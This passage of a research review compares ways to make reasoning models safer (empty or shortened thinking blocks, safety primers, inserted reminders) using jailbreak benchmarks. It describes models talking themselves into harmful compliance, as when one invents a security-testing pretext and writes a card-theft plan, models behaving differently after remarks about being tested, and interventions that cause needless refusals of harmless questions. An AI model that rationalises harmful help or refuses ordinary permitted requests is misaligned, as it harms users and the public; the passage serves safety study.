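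The two teams' results for LessThink agree well. On the 60-prompt version of StrongREJECT with random sampling, Jiang and colleagues found that 37.7% of the 1.5B model's responses and 11.3% of the 7B model's were unsafe. Jeung and colleagues, using a graded scale and a different judge, got scores of 36.5 and 11.3.

### Unsafe thoughts and unsafe answers

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model with no reasoning trace cannot write unsafe thoughts that would lead it to an unsafe answer. As evidence, they used Llama-Guard to judge thoughts and answers separately for the six distillations and the full R1.

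| Benchmark | Both safe | Safe thought, unsafe answer | Unsafe thought, safe answer | Both unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrongREJECT | 41.1% | 1.7% | 22.4% | 34.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 49.0% | 6.5% | 8.1% | 36.5% |

On StrongREJECT, 61% of unsafe thoughts preceded an unsafe answer, and only 4% of safe thoughts did. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 82% and 12%. The association is strong, but it does not establish that the thought affects the answer. A request that is easy for the model to refuse will tend to produce both a safe thought and a safe answer, even if the thought has no effect.

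The same table indicates that ZeroThink changed the answers themselves and did not score well merely because Llama-Guard had no trace to flag. Judged without their traces, 36.5% of the StrongREJECT answers and 43% of the WildJailbreak answers were unsafe. With ZeroThink, unsafe responses fell to 5% or less on StrongREJECT and 11% or less on WildJailbreak in every distillation.

LessThink is a harder test of the explanation. Its trace is one harmless sentence, so there are no unsafe thoughts to follow, yet the 7B model responded unsafely to more than a third of the disguised requests. Keeping harmful content out of the trace is therefore not enough to prevent harmful answers.

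*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a shorter trace by having GPT-4o summarise the model's original reasoning and placing the summary in a closed thinking block. On WildJailbreak, the 70B Llama distillation refused 28% of requests with its own trace, 31% with the summary and 89% with an empty block. Shortening the trace while keeping its conclusion therefore gave almost no extra protection against disguised requests.

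Another experiment kept the first sentence of the original trace in front of the summary. OpenThinker-7B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from a Qwen chat model, refused 37.3% of StrongREJECT requests with its own trace and 50.8% with the summary alone. Putting the original first sentence back lowered the rate to 37.5%, which removed nearly all of the gain. OpenThinker-32B lost about two thirds of its gain in the same way. In the other three models, the first sentence changed the refusal rate on StrongREJECT by less than 2 percentage points.

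### Models that reason their way into complying

A trace can do damage even if it contains no dangerous instructions. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes models that notice a request is harmful and then invent a reason to help. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, the model s1.1-7B writes that this is a serious crime, suggests that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and produces the plan. The user had said nothing about security work. In other traces, models suppose that the question is hypothetical or that the act might be legal in the user's country.

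Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the model supplies the kind of excuse that an attacker would otherwise have to write. They tested nine reasoning models, including the 7B and 8B distillations, on 313 StrongREJECT prompts, with 500 tokens of thinking per prompt. GPT-5 scored the final answers from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful. The reasoning models complied with 60% to 95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the same models before reasoning training.

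GPT-5 also searched the traces for self-jailbreaking sentences. On 250 traces that people had labelled, it identified those containing such sentences with 93.9% precision and 93.0% recall. The self-jailbreaking models had the information needed to refuse. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had already written that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach directly asked several of these models whether a request was safe, the models correctly classified 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT prompts as unsafe.

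To test whether these sentences matter, Yong and Bach looked inside s1.1-7B. By running its parent model with contrasting system prompts, they found one direction in its activations (the numbers a model computes internally) that tracks compliance and another that tracks how harmful the request appears to the model. At layer $l$, with activation $h_l$ and direction $v_l$, the score is

$$\frac{\langle h_l, v_l \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

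where $V$ joins the direction vectors of all layers. They then took 102 traces with a self-jailbreaking sentence, stopped at that sentence, and regenerated it until GPT-5 no longer classed it as self-jailbreaking. All the text before it stayed the same. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements changed the two scores by −0.2 and 0.1, which is indistinguishable from no change.

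This comparison is good evidence that the sentences change the model's internal state, but weaker evidence about its answers, because it measures activations and not how many requests the model went on to refuse. In a further test, Yong and Bach added the harmfulness direction to the activations just after a self-jailbreaking sentence, and the more strongly they added it, the more often the model refused. The model could therefore still refuse at that point, but the test doesn't show that it would have refused without the sentence.

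They suggest that ZeroThink works by preventing self-jailbreaking, since a model that does not think has no opportunity to persuade itself to comply. But in their own data, self-jailbreaking accounts for only 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, and they say other mechanisms may explain the rest. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the unmodified 7B distillation responded unsafely to 63.6% of the StrongREJECT prompts. If removing self-jailbreaking had prevented 60% of those failures and no others, about 25% of the responses would still have been unsafe, but with ZeroThink only 0.3% were.

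A second study found a much higher share. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, with one model judging whether the reasoning model recognised the risk in its trace and Llama-Guard judging the final answer. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the reasoning model had recognised the risk before answering. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%.

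Most of the disagreement seems to come from the definition. Of the R1 cases, Mao and colleagues classed 57% as warnings, where the model decides a disclaimer makes answering acceptable, and 41% as reinterpretations of the user's intent. The reinterpretations are closest to what Yong and Bach describe, and they make up about 38% of R1's failures. That is within Yong and Bach's range of 20% to 60%, although the benchmarks and most of the models differ. The broader figure is mainly evidence that these models rarely fail because they miss the danger.

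A self-jailbreaking sentence also has its effect only when the model is inclined to comply. When Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with as few as 50 added examples of safety reasoning, its refusal rate rose above 95%, even though about 37% of its safe responses still contained such sentences.

### What the model does when it answers at once

Reasoning can only undermine a refusal if the model would otherwise refuse. Jiang and colleagues say the R1 models have a "strong instinct on safety" that appears when the reasoning trace is removed. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that the strength of this instinct depends heavily on how a model was made. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they measured refusal rates for five reasoning models and, where one existed, the chat model each was fine-tuned from.

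| Reasoning model | StrongREJECT: chat model | With thinking | Empty block | WildJailbreak: chat model | With thinking | Empty block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2% | 37.3% | 79.8% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0% | 46.0% | 88.5% | 13.3% | 5.8% | 9.4% |
| s1.1-32B | 95.0% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 13.3% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| R1 Llama 70B | 95.6% | 89.2% | 99.2% | 19.5% | 28.3% | 89.1% |
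| QwQ-32B | – | 95.0% | 98.3% | – | 10.7% | 59.7% |

In the first three models, leaving the thinking block empty (ZeroThink) mostly restores the refusals that reasoning training removed. The original chat models refused about 95% of plain harmful requests but few disguised ones. The reasoning models trained from them, when run with no thinking, refused 65% to 89% of the plain requests and very few of the disguised ones. ZeroThink is almost useless against jailbreaks in these models because the original chat models had little resistance to restore.

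The 70B distillation, by contrast, refused 89.1% of the disguised requests with an empty thinking block, while the chat model it was built from refused 19.5%. That resistance can't have come from the chat model, so it probably came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning data. If some of the general samples in that data were refusals without reasoning, the distillations could have learned to associate an empty block with refusing. Nobody has checked this, but it would explain why ZeroThink works much better on the R1 family than on similar models.

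The unmodified 70B distillation scores very differently in the two studies. Zhao and colleagues found that it refused 89.2% of StrongREJECT requests, while Jiang and colleagues rated only 55.3% of its responses as safe. On WildJailbreak the order reverses, with 28.3% refused and 67.2% rated safe. The results probably differ because Jiang and colleagues also penalise unsafe reasoning traces and accept answers that neither refuse nor do harm.

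### Longer thinking and second thoughts

On StrongREJECT, MoreThink raised the share of safe responses by 26 to 32 points in the three largest distillations, by 15 in the 8B model, and by 12 in the smallest. These gains are inconsistent with a simple rule that less thinking is safer. Jiang and colleagues hypothesize that a long trace lets the model review its reasoning and notice where it is heading, and they support this with an example response.

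On plain requests, larger models gained more from reflection, as one would expect if catching one's own mistakes takes ability. The 14B model's rise from 42.8% to 73.2% means that many more of its responses switched from unsafe to safe than from safe to unsafe. On disguised requests, reflection seems to achieve very little. The models from 7B to 32B gained between 1.6 and 3.2 points, while the standard error of such a difference is more than 4 points. Only the 1.5B model improved clearly, by 12.4 points. If a model accepts a cover story early on, thinking for longer may only extend its reasoning within that story.

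MoreThink also changes two things at once, since it lengthens the trace and can insert a word that invites doubt, "Wait". Ri and colleagues separated the two in newer models by blocking the end tag without writing anything in its place, so the model had to continue with its next most likely words. The extra thinking changed harmful compliance very little. The results could differ because the models do, but it could equally be that MoreThink's benefit comes from "Wait" rather than from the extra length.

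Up to the point where these newer models would naturally stop thinking, more thinking mostly made them comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was the exception. Model size may also matter. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking increased risk in the smallest and largest Qwen3 models and reduced it in the mid-sized ones.

In *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) capped the full R1's output at 256, 512 or about 8,000 tokens and tested it against many kinds of attack. A judging model from their own company, HydroX AI, scored the safety of the text from 0 to 1. Short outputs tended to score lower. With a larger cap, scores improved for attacks that hide forbidden words in pictures made of text characters, but fell beyond 512 tokens for attacks written in cipher or in several languages. Li and colleagues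 attribute the improvements to disclaimers and self-correction.

The design cannot distinguish self-correction from incomplete output. The software stops generation at the cap, but the model has no information about the limit, so the first 256 tokens follow the same probabilities whether the limit is 256 or 8,000. R1 often needs more than 256 tokens to finish its trace, so the judge must have scored many fragments that broke off before any answer, including some that would have ended in a refusal. This makes the experiment a poor guide to ZeroThink or LessThink, where the model reaches an answer. The variation between attacks is more informative, because it shows that the later part of an R1 response can make it either safer or more dangerous.

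Studies that compare traces of different natural lengths have a similar difficulty. Refusing takes fewer words than explaining how to do something, so a long trace may be a consequence of the decision to comply. Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe responses tend to be longer than safe ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the 70B distillation's traces on StrongREJECT averaged 505 tokens where it did better than its parent chat model and 781 where it did worse. They also cut traces off at between 10% and 90% of their natural length, and the best cut-off differed between benchmarks. They call this procedure "Less-thinking", but it keeps the model's real reasoning and is unrelated to the fixed sentence in LessThink.

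## What do these methods cost in reasoning ability and needless refusals?

In most of the R1 distillations, starting the reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" reduces accuracy on hard mathematics and science almost not at all, while closing the thinking block early lowers it by 5 to 30 percentage points. Needless refusals depend mainly on the model's size and how explicit the inserted text is. One sentence about being an honest assistant adds very few refusals in the larger models, but a long reminder about forbidden content makes a 7B model refuse nearly a third of harmless questions that sound alarming.

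### Accuracy on mathematics and science

Jeung and colleagues tested the same five distillations on three sets of difficult questions. AIME24 has 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. GPQA has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, most of them easier than those in AIME24. This table gives the mean of the three percentages.

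| Model | Untouched | Primer | ZeroThink | LessThink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 52.2 | 49.5 | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 65.3 | 64.7 | 47.3 | 40.8 |
| Llama 8B | 62.7 | 62.2 | 57.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 75.6 | 76.1 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 74.9 | 74.1 | 55.2 | 49.9 |

With the primer, the four larger models' average scores stayed within 1 point of their averages without it. Each of these changes is smaller than the effect of a single AIME24 problem, which is worth 1.1 points in the average. The 1.5B model lost nearly 3 points.

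Truncated thinking removes much of the models' reasoning ability. With an empty thinking block, the 14B model averaged 45.5, lower than the 1.5B model with its normal reasoning. The next table breaks down the losses by benchmark. The AIME24 columns give the number of problems solved out of 30, and the MATH500 columns give percentages.

| Model | AIME24, untouched | AIME24, primer | AIME24, ZeroThink | AIME24, LessThink | MATH500, untouched | MATH500, primer | MATH500, ZeroThink | MATH500, LessThink |
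| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 11 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 85.2 | 80.6 | 72.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 14 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 94.8 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 8B | 16 | 16 | 12 | 3 | 90.4 | 80.6 | 86.2 | 66.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 21 | 22 | 4 | 6 | 94.8 | 93.8 | 76.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 19 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 82.6 | 80.8 |

The losses are largest on the hardest problems. ZeroThink lowered MATH500 scores by 4 to 19 points, but on AIME24 the 14B model went from solving 21 of the 30 problems to solving 4. With so few problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, or nearly three problems, so a difference of one or two problems could easily be chance. The fall from 21 to 4 is more than five standard errors. On GPQA, ZeroThink lowered the scores of the 7B, 14B and 32B models by 13 to 17 points.

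LessThink has few advantages over ZeroThink. It leads to more harmful answers in nearly every test. Its average accuracy is also lower in three of the five models and at most 1.5 points higher in the other two.

### The exception at 8B

With the primer, the 8B Llama model's MATH500 score fell from 90.4% to 80.6%. That is a loss of 49 problems out of 500, or more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's average score barely changed, from 62.7 to 62.2, because its GPQA score rose by 8 points. That gain amounts to 16 questions and is well within the range of chance.

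Counting correct answers instead of averaging percentages gives a less favorable result. The unmodified 8B model answered 556 of the 728 questions correctly, compared with 523 with the primer and 533 with ZeroThink's empty block. For this model, ZeroThink was slightly more accurate overall than the primer and far safer, although the primer still did better on AIME24.

Jeung and colleagues do not discuss this fall. The 8B model finished MATH500 about 30% faster with the primer, while its time on GPQA barely changed, so the primer may have made it stop reasoning too early on mathematics problems. Their trained version of the 8B model also lost accuracy on MATH500, scoring 84.0%, which suggests that this model is unusually sensitive to the primer. Operators should therefore test a primer on their own model and task before relying on an average.

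### Asking for brevity and enforcing it

LessThink tells the model that it can answer "without thinking much" and closes the thinking block. Either step might reduce accuracy. An experiment in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* helps to separate their effects. The researchers started the trace with a similar sentence, "I need to solve it without thinking too much", but left the block open. They tested three models on 500 problems from the MATH dataset.

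| Model | Accuracy, untouched | Accuracy, request for brevity | Reasoning tokens, untouched | Reasoning tokens, request for brevity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 Qwen 14B | 89.4% | 88.6% | 3,281 | 2,494 |
| R1 Qwen 32B | 90.8% | 90.0% | 3,101 | 2,388 |
| QwQ-32B | 90.0% | 90.6% | 3,926 | 3,781 |

The two distilled models wrote about 23% less and lost 0.8 points each, which is too little to distinguish from chance. LessThink lowered the same two models' MATH500 scores by 17 and 14 points. The two studies set up their tests differently, but the gap is large enough to conclude that most of LessThink's damage comes from closing the block. A model that decides for itself when to stop can reason much less and still get nearly as many answers right.

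The same paper gives some evidence that inserting a sentence does little harm to ordinary work. In a test of whether models follow the main task and ignore stray instructions in a document, the researchers inserted a reminder to follow only the main task. When they removed the stray instructions, the reminder changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings of six models' answers by less than 1.5 points out of 100. The reminder has nothing to do with safety, so the result supports the general method more than any particular primer.

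### Running time

A model that writes fewer tokens answers sooner and costs less to run. Jeung and colleagues measured how many seconds two models took on the three benchmarks.

| Model and method | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME24 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B, untouched | 1,244 | 2,287 | 1,056 | 1,529 |
| Qwen 7B, primer | 1,355 | 1,906 | 981 | 1,414 |
| Qwen 7B, ZeroThink | 450 | 123 | 819 | 464 |
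| Qwen 7B, LessThink | 449 | 118 | 839 | 469 |
| Llama 8B, untouched | 3,694 | 4,160 | 1,407 | 3,087 |
| Llama 8B, primer | 2,572 | 4,148 | 1,138 | 2,619 |
| Llama 8B, ZeroThink | 3,729 | 3,917 | 1,423 | 3,023 |
| Llama 8B, LessThink | 1,306 | 402 | 1,195 | 968 |

The primer adds only a few tokens, and on average both models finished slightly sooner with it. Truncated thinking cut the 7B model's time by about 70%. LessThink cut the 8B model's time by almost as much, but ZeroThink cut it by only 2%.

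The 8B model most likely went on reasoning in its answer after the empty block. This is an inference, because the paper gives times without token counts, but it fits the accuracy results. With ZeroThink, the model took nearly its full time and kept most of its accuracy, averaging 57.2, whereas with LessThink it took less than a third of the time and averaged 36.6. A model that only stated final answers would be unlikely to spend an hour on 500 mathematics problems and get 86% of them right.

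ZeroThink reduced this model's harmful answers about as much as it reduced the Qwen models', so reasoning in the answer did not make this model unsafe. The model may reason in its answers to mathematics problems but refuse harmful requests at once. If so, ZeroThink gives it a better balance of safety and accuracy than it gives the Qwen models, but does not save time.

### Newer models keep reasoning in the answer

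The same behaviour is common in more recent models. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, studied what models write when a user or operator switches their thinking off. They separated each final answer from the text around it and used GPT-5.5 to judge whether that text contained a step of inference, such as a calculation or an elimination. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 98.8% of the time.

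With thinking switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. The models Lei and colleagues tested reasoned less on multiple-choice questions and least on yes-or-no questions. Rewriting the same question with a list of possible answers also made it easier to produce an answer without visible reasoning, so subject difficulty can't explain the whole pattern.

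The running times for the 7B distillation match this. ZeroThink cut them by 95% on GPQA, which is multiple choice, but by only 22% on AIME24, where the model has to produce a number. Even the 7B model seems to have written long solutions in its answers to the hardest open-ended problems.

When Lei and colleagues strictly instructed five newer models to give only the answer, the share of open-ended responses that did so rose from near zero to about 40%. Mean accuracy fell by about 15 points, though accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable. A newer model may lose little accuracy when an operator skips its thinking block, partly because it reasons in its response instead. If the operator prevents that too, accuracy falls.

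Some tasks need little reasoning. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, such as finding letters in a string. Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked factual questions and found that thinking raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models. The effect ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper attributes many of the losses to models refusing more often when they think.

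These two results suggest that an operator who mainly serves simple requests could skip the thinking and lose little performance. They are a poor guide to competition mathematics, where the R1 distillations lost the most. Both results also came from turning thinking off with the models' own switches, and a model trained by its developer to answer without thinking may lose less than a distillation given an empty thinking block.

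### Refusals of harmless questions

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* measured needless refusals with the 250 harmless requests in XSTest. It counted only full answers as compliance, so hesitant, partial answers were failures.

The Qwen distillations originally answered nearly 100% of the alarming but harmless questions. Adding the honest-assistant sentence lowered that rate by less than 2 percentage points in the 14B and 32B models, or fewer than five questions out of 250. The commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered between 90% and 96%, so the 32B model still answered more of the questions than either.

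Compliance fell further in the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama models. The researchers suggest that small models are worse at telling a harmless question that contains a frightening word from a dangerous one. That is plausible, since the sentence relies on the model's own judgement. Combining the sentence with a safety prompt also lowered compliance more, though the fall was usually below 10 points in the medium and large models. The main exception was the strict "goal priority" prompt.

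A phrase that expresses more suspicion of the request can do much more damage. In *ReasoningGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inserted the word "Wait", a reminder to be a responsible AI and a question about whether the model should be answering at all. They tested this in the 8B Llama distillation and scored XSTest with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The two F1 scores they report were 0.37 and 0.56 with the phrase at the very start of the trace, and 0.95 and 0.84 with it after the first sentence.

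Waiting one sentence therefore avoided most of the needless refusals, perhaps because the model had already restated what the user wanted. But it also raised the two failure rates on SORRY-Bench, one from 4% to 18% and the other from 24% to 45%. Wang and colleagues use this comparison to argue for choosing the position based on the model's attention, which kept most of the benefit of both positions.

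Jeung and colleagues' primer is the best known, but they did not test it for needless refusals. All their safety prompts were harmful, and their harmless tests covered mathematics, science, code and general knowledge. A model that refused many of those harmless questions would have scored badly, so the accuracy results rule out indiscriminate refusal in most of the models. But the questions rarely sound dangerous, so they are a weak test of whether a model refuses harmless questions that do. Ri and colleagues found that the primer increased needless refusals in the four newer models they tested.

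The same gap affects ZeroThink and LessThink. An empty thinking block made the distillations refuse or safely answer nearly every harmful request, but a model that refused any request containing an alarming word would get the same score. Until someone runs the R1 distillations on XSTest with an empty thinking block, we won't know how often ZeroThink makes them refuse harmless requests.

### One reminder in three places

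The most complete comparison of benefits and drawbacks is for the 7B Qwen distillation. Kim and colleagues placed their long reminder about 14 kinds of forbidden content in the user's prompt, in the thinking block or in the answer. For each position, they measured how often the model responded safely to harmful JailbreakBench requests, how often it refused harmless XSTest requests, and how many of 500 mathematics problems it solved correctly.

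| Position of the reminder | Safe answers, JailbreakBench | Refusals, harmless XSTest | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Refusals, MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% | 0.0% |
| Thinking block | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% | 0.0% |
| Answer | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% | 9.2% |

Needless refusals increased greatly wherever the reminder was inserted. Of these positions, the thinking block gave the best safety score and the smallest loss in mathematics, but that loss was still 8.8 points, or nearly four standard errors. (The paper's text gives the loss as 14.0 points, but its table lists that figure for the answer position.) The adaptive version, which inserts the reminder only when a signal triggers it, lost just 2.2 points.

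When the reminder was in the thinking block, none of the 500 answers contained a refusal phrase, so refusals can't explain the drop in mathematics performance. Kim and colleagues' limit of 4,096 thinking tokens may have contributed, because the reminder and any discussion of it use up part of that allowance. The same reminder might reduce performance less with a full-length trace.

The number of insertions matters too. The adaptive version inserts the reminder at most once per response, but the paper doesn't say how many times the always-insert version does. It describes that version as "constantly enforcing constraints", which could mean that the software repeated a text of about 70 words throughout the trace. If so, the 31.6% refusal rate would overstate how often the model would refuse with the same text placed once at the start.

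The list of refusal phrases may also inflate the measured refusal rate, because it includes "illegal", "unethical" and "As an". A model that has just read a reminder about crime may well mention that something is illegal and then answer the question properly. Such answers probably account for some of the 27-point increase, though it would be surprising if they accounted for most of it.

### Harmful answers avoided and needless refusals added

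Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the requests are harmful. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 alarming-looking requests, of which 100 are harmful. Placing the reminder in the thinking block reduces harmful answers from 47% to 0%, which prevents 47 harmful answers. It also raises needless refusals from 4.4% to 31.6%, which adds about 245 refusals among the 900 harmless requests. The operator therefore refuses about five more harmless requests for each harmful answer prevented.

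To generalise this, let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $a$ the fall in the rate of harmful answers and $b$ the rise in the rate of needless refusals. Among $N$ requests, the reminder avoids $Nha$ harmful answers and adds $N(1-h)b$ needless refusals. The two are equal when

$$h = \frac{b}{a+b} = \frac{0.272}{0.47+0.272} \approx 0.37$$

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful answers avoided per 1,000 | Needless refusals added per 1,000 |
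| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5 | 269 |
| 10% | 47 | 245 |
| 37% | 174 | 171 |
| 50% | 235 | 136 |

The break-even point hardly depends on the judging method. It rises from 37% to 38% when refusal phrases are counted instead of using Llama-Guard's labels, because the measured gain on JailbreakBench falls from 47 points to 44.

Equal numbers are not necessarily equal harms. If one harmful answer is as bad as $w$ needless refusals, the reminder is worthwhile when

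$$w > \frac{(1-h)\,b}{h\,a}$$

If 10% of requests are harmful, $w$ must be above 5.2, and if 1% are, it must be above 57. One set of instructions for a weapon could easily matter more than 57 refused questions about killing a Python process, but a vague reply that a classifier flagged probably would not.

The short honest-assistant sentence does much better on the same calculation. In the 32B model, it raised full refusals of unsafe XSTest requests by about 40 points and lowered compliance with safe ones by less than 2. Among the same 1,000 requests with 10% harmful, it would add about 40 correct refusals and lose at most 18 answers, and the break-even share of harmful requests falls below 5%. This is a larger model with a different judge, so the wording explains only part of the difference. The short sentence also leaves many more harmful requests unrefused, which may be unacceptable to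 an operator who faces very dangerous requests.

### Ordinary requests and flagged requests

XSTest overstates how many needless refusals an operator would see, because most real requests, such as those for recipes, letters or code, do not sound dangerous. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the reminder that made the 7B model refuse 31.6% of harmless XSTest requests led to no refusals among 500 mathematics problems. If 2% of an operator's harmless requests sounded as alarming as those in XSTest, and the reminder did not affect refusals of the rest, it would add about 5 needless refusals per 1,000 harmless requests.

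The loss of accuracy affects a wider range of requests than needless refusals do. A fall of 8.8 points on mathematics means 88 more wrong answers per 1,000 problems, whether or not the problems sound dangerous. A long reminder would harm most ordinary users more through poorer reasoning than through refusals. With a short primer, most of the distilled models lose almost no accuracy, which is the main argument for using one on every request.

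An operator could instead run a classifier on each request and add the text only when the classifier flags the request. Suppose 10,000 requests include 100 harmful ones, 400 harmless ones that sound alarming and 9,500 ordinary ones. If the classifier flags all 500 alarming requests and no others, the long reminder prevents 47 harmful answers and adds about 109 needless refusals, the same as if the operator had added it to every request. But the model reasons as usual on the 9,500 ordinary requests.

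Reducing the needless refusals requires a classifier that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming. If the classifier stopped flagging 300 of the 400 harmless requests, half of the flagged requests would be harmful, and the reminder would avoid 47 harmful answers while adding 27 needless refusals. But a stricter classifier will miss some harmful requests, especially disguised ones, and every ten it misses would lead to about five more harmful answers.

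Flagging also affects the choice between a primer and an empty block. ZeroThink's main known drawback is that it harms hard reasoning, but few requests that a safety classifier flags involve competition mathematics. Using ZeroThink only on flagged requests would therefore keep most of its safety benefit with little loss of accuracy. Its rate of needless refusals, which has not been measured, would then matter most, because the harmless requests it handled would be ones that sound dangerous.

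## Do the effects carry over to other models?

A safety primer also reduces harmful compliance in newer reasoning models from other developers, but the size of the reduction varies widely, and in some models the primer adds many needless refusals. Skipping the thinking carries over less well. An empty thinking block removes close to 90% of the measured harm in the R1 distillations, but it does little against disguised requests in the Qwen3 models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complies with harmful requests more often when it does not think.

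### Two models with the same teacher

The models most closely related to an R1 distillation are the other R1 distillations, because all learned from the same large model. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether two of them react to the same opening words in the same way. They took opening sentences from the 8B Llama distillation's traces, put each one back at the start of that model's thinking block, and let the model finish the trace and answer 15 times. They repeated this with the same sentences in the 7B Qwen distillation. A judge scored the final answers on StrongREJECT's scale, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

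The table gives the average scores for one request, which asks for a lesson in identity theft.

| Opening sentence contains | 8B Llama | 7B Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "someone is asking me how to" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "this really concerning question where someone is asking" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone" | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone could" | 0.87 | 1.00 |
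| "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All five sentences restate the same request. Both models nearly always refuse when the sentence attributes the request to another person, but they usually comply when it frames the question as the model's own project.

The pattern holds for the other five requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues print, which bring the total to 28 sentences. Nine of these say that someone, or "the user", is asking for something. None of the nine averaged more than 0.07 in the Llama model or 0.15 in the Qwen model. Fourteen present the task as the model's own, and these averaged 0.75 in the Llama model and 0.88 in the Qwen model. Across all 28 sentences, the two models' scores correlate at 0.95. The scores fall on opposite sides of 0.5 for only five sentences, and in each case the Qwen model is more compliant.

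Compliance seems to depend on whether the opening has the model considering a request or already working on the task. The phrase "trying to figure out" does not cause compliance by itself. An opening in which the model is trying to figure out "how to approach this query" scored 0.00 in the Llama model and 0.33 in the Qwen model.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models may have inherited these associations from R1, but they did not try the sentences on R1 itself or try sentences from the Qwen model on the Llama model. Another possible explanation is that any model trained on enough English text would connect "someone is asking me" with stepping back from a request. Trying the same 28 sentences on a model with a different teacher would help decide between the two explanations.

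The size of the effect also depends on the chosen prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked requests for which different traces from the Llama model led to opposite outcomes, and each trace led to the same outcome almost every time. An opening sentence could not make such a difference on a request that a model always refuses. Even so, the match between the two models is consistent with the primer results, in which "Let's think about safety first" cut each model's average harm score by 59%.

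### Inserted sentences in other families

Models outside the R1 family also respond to small changes of wording in their reasoning traces. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) took traces from Qwen3-32B, made by Alibaba's Qwen team, for 52 harmful prompts. They replaced one sentence in each trace with a short remark about what the user might be testing, then sampled 50 continuations from each edited trace. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 percentage points between a remark about the model's ability to follow complex instructions and one about its ability to refuse. Olmo-3-32B-Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, showed similar trends. These remarks are not safety primers, but they are also fixed texts and are about the same length.

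A related test gave different results in different models. Earlier work on Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had found that compliance changed when a trace included the model's own remark about being tested. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off Qwen3-32B's traces just before such a remark, the model wrote a similar remark in 66% of the continuations. Some models evidently return to their usual reasoning after an interruption. A primer may have less effect on these models, because after the safety sentence they can resume the trace they would have written anyway.

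### The primer in four newer models

Ri and colleagues ran the main test of the primer itself outside the R1 family, using four open models from different developers: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B. They started each model's thinking block with "Let's think about safety first." and let the model continue for up to 16,384 tokens.

They deliberately made the test difficult. The 2,500 harmful prompts consist of 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and the 500 in FORTRESS, a benchmark of expert-written requests for help with weapons, terrorism and serious crime. The 2,885 harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, FalseReject and CoCoNot, which collect innocent requests that models wrongly refuse. Easier prompts would have left little to measure. Without any primer, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 10.4% of StrongREJECT's requests but 44.9%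 of FORTRESS's.

Four safety classifiers from different developers labelled each final answer as a refusal or not. An answer's score is the share of classifiers that labelled it a refusal. The classifiers did not receive the reasoning trace, so cautious reasoning before a harmful answer does not raise the score.

| Model | ASR, no primer | ASR, primer | ORR, no primer | ORR, primer | ASR points removed per ORR point added |
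| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 68.2% | 6.0% | 13.5% | 2.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 30.7% | 21.2% | 49.1% | 1.4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 71.9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 22.5% | 44.9% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

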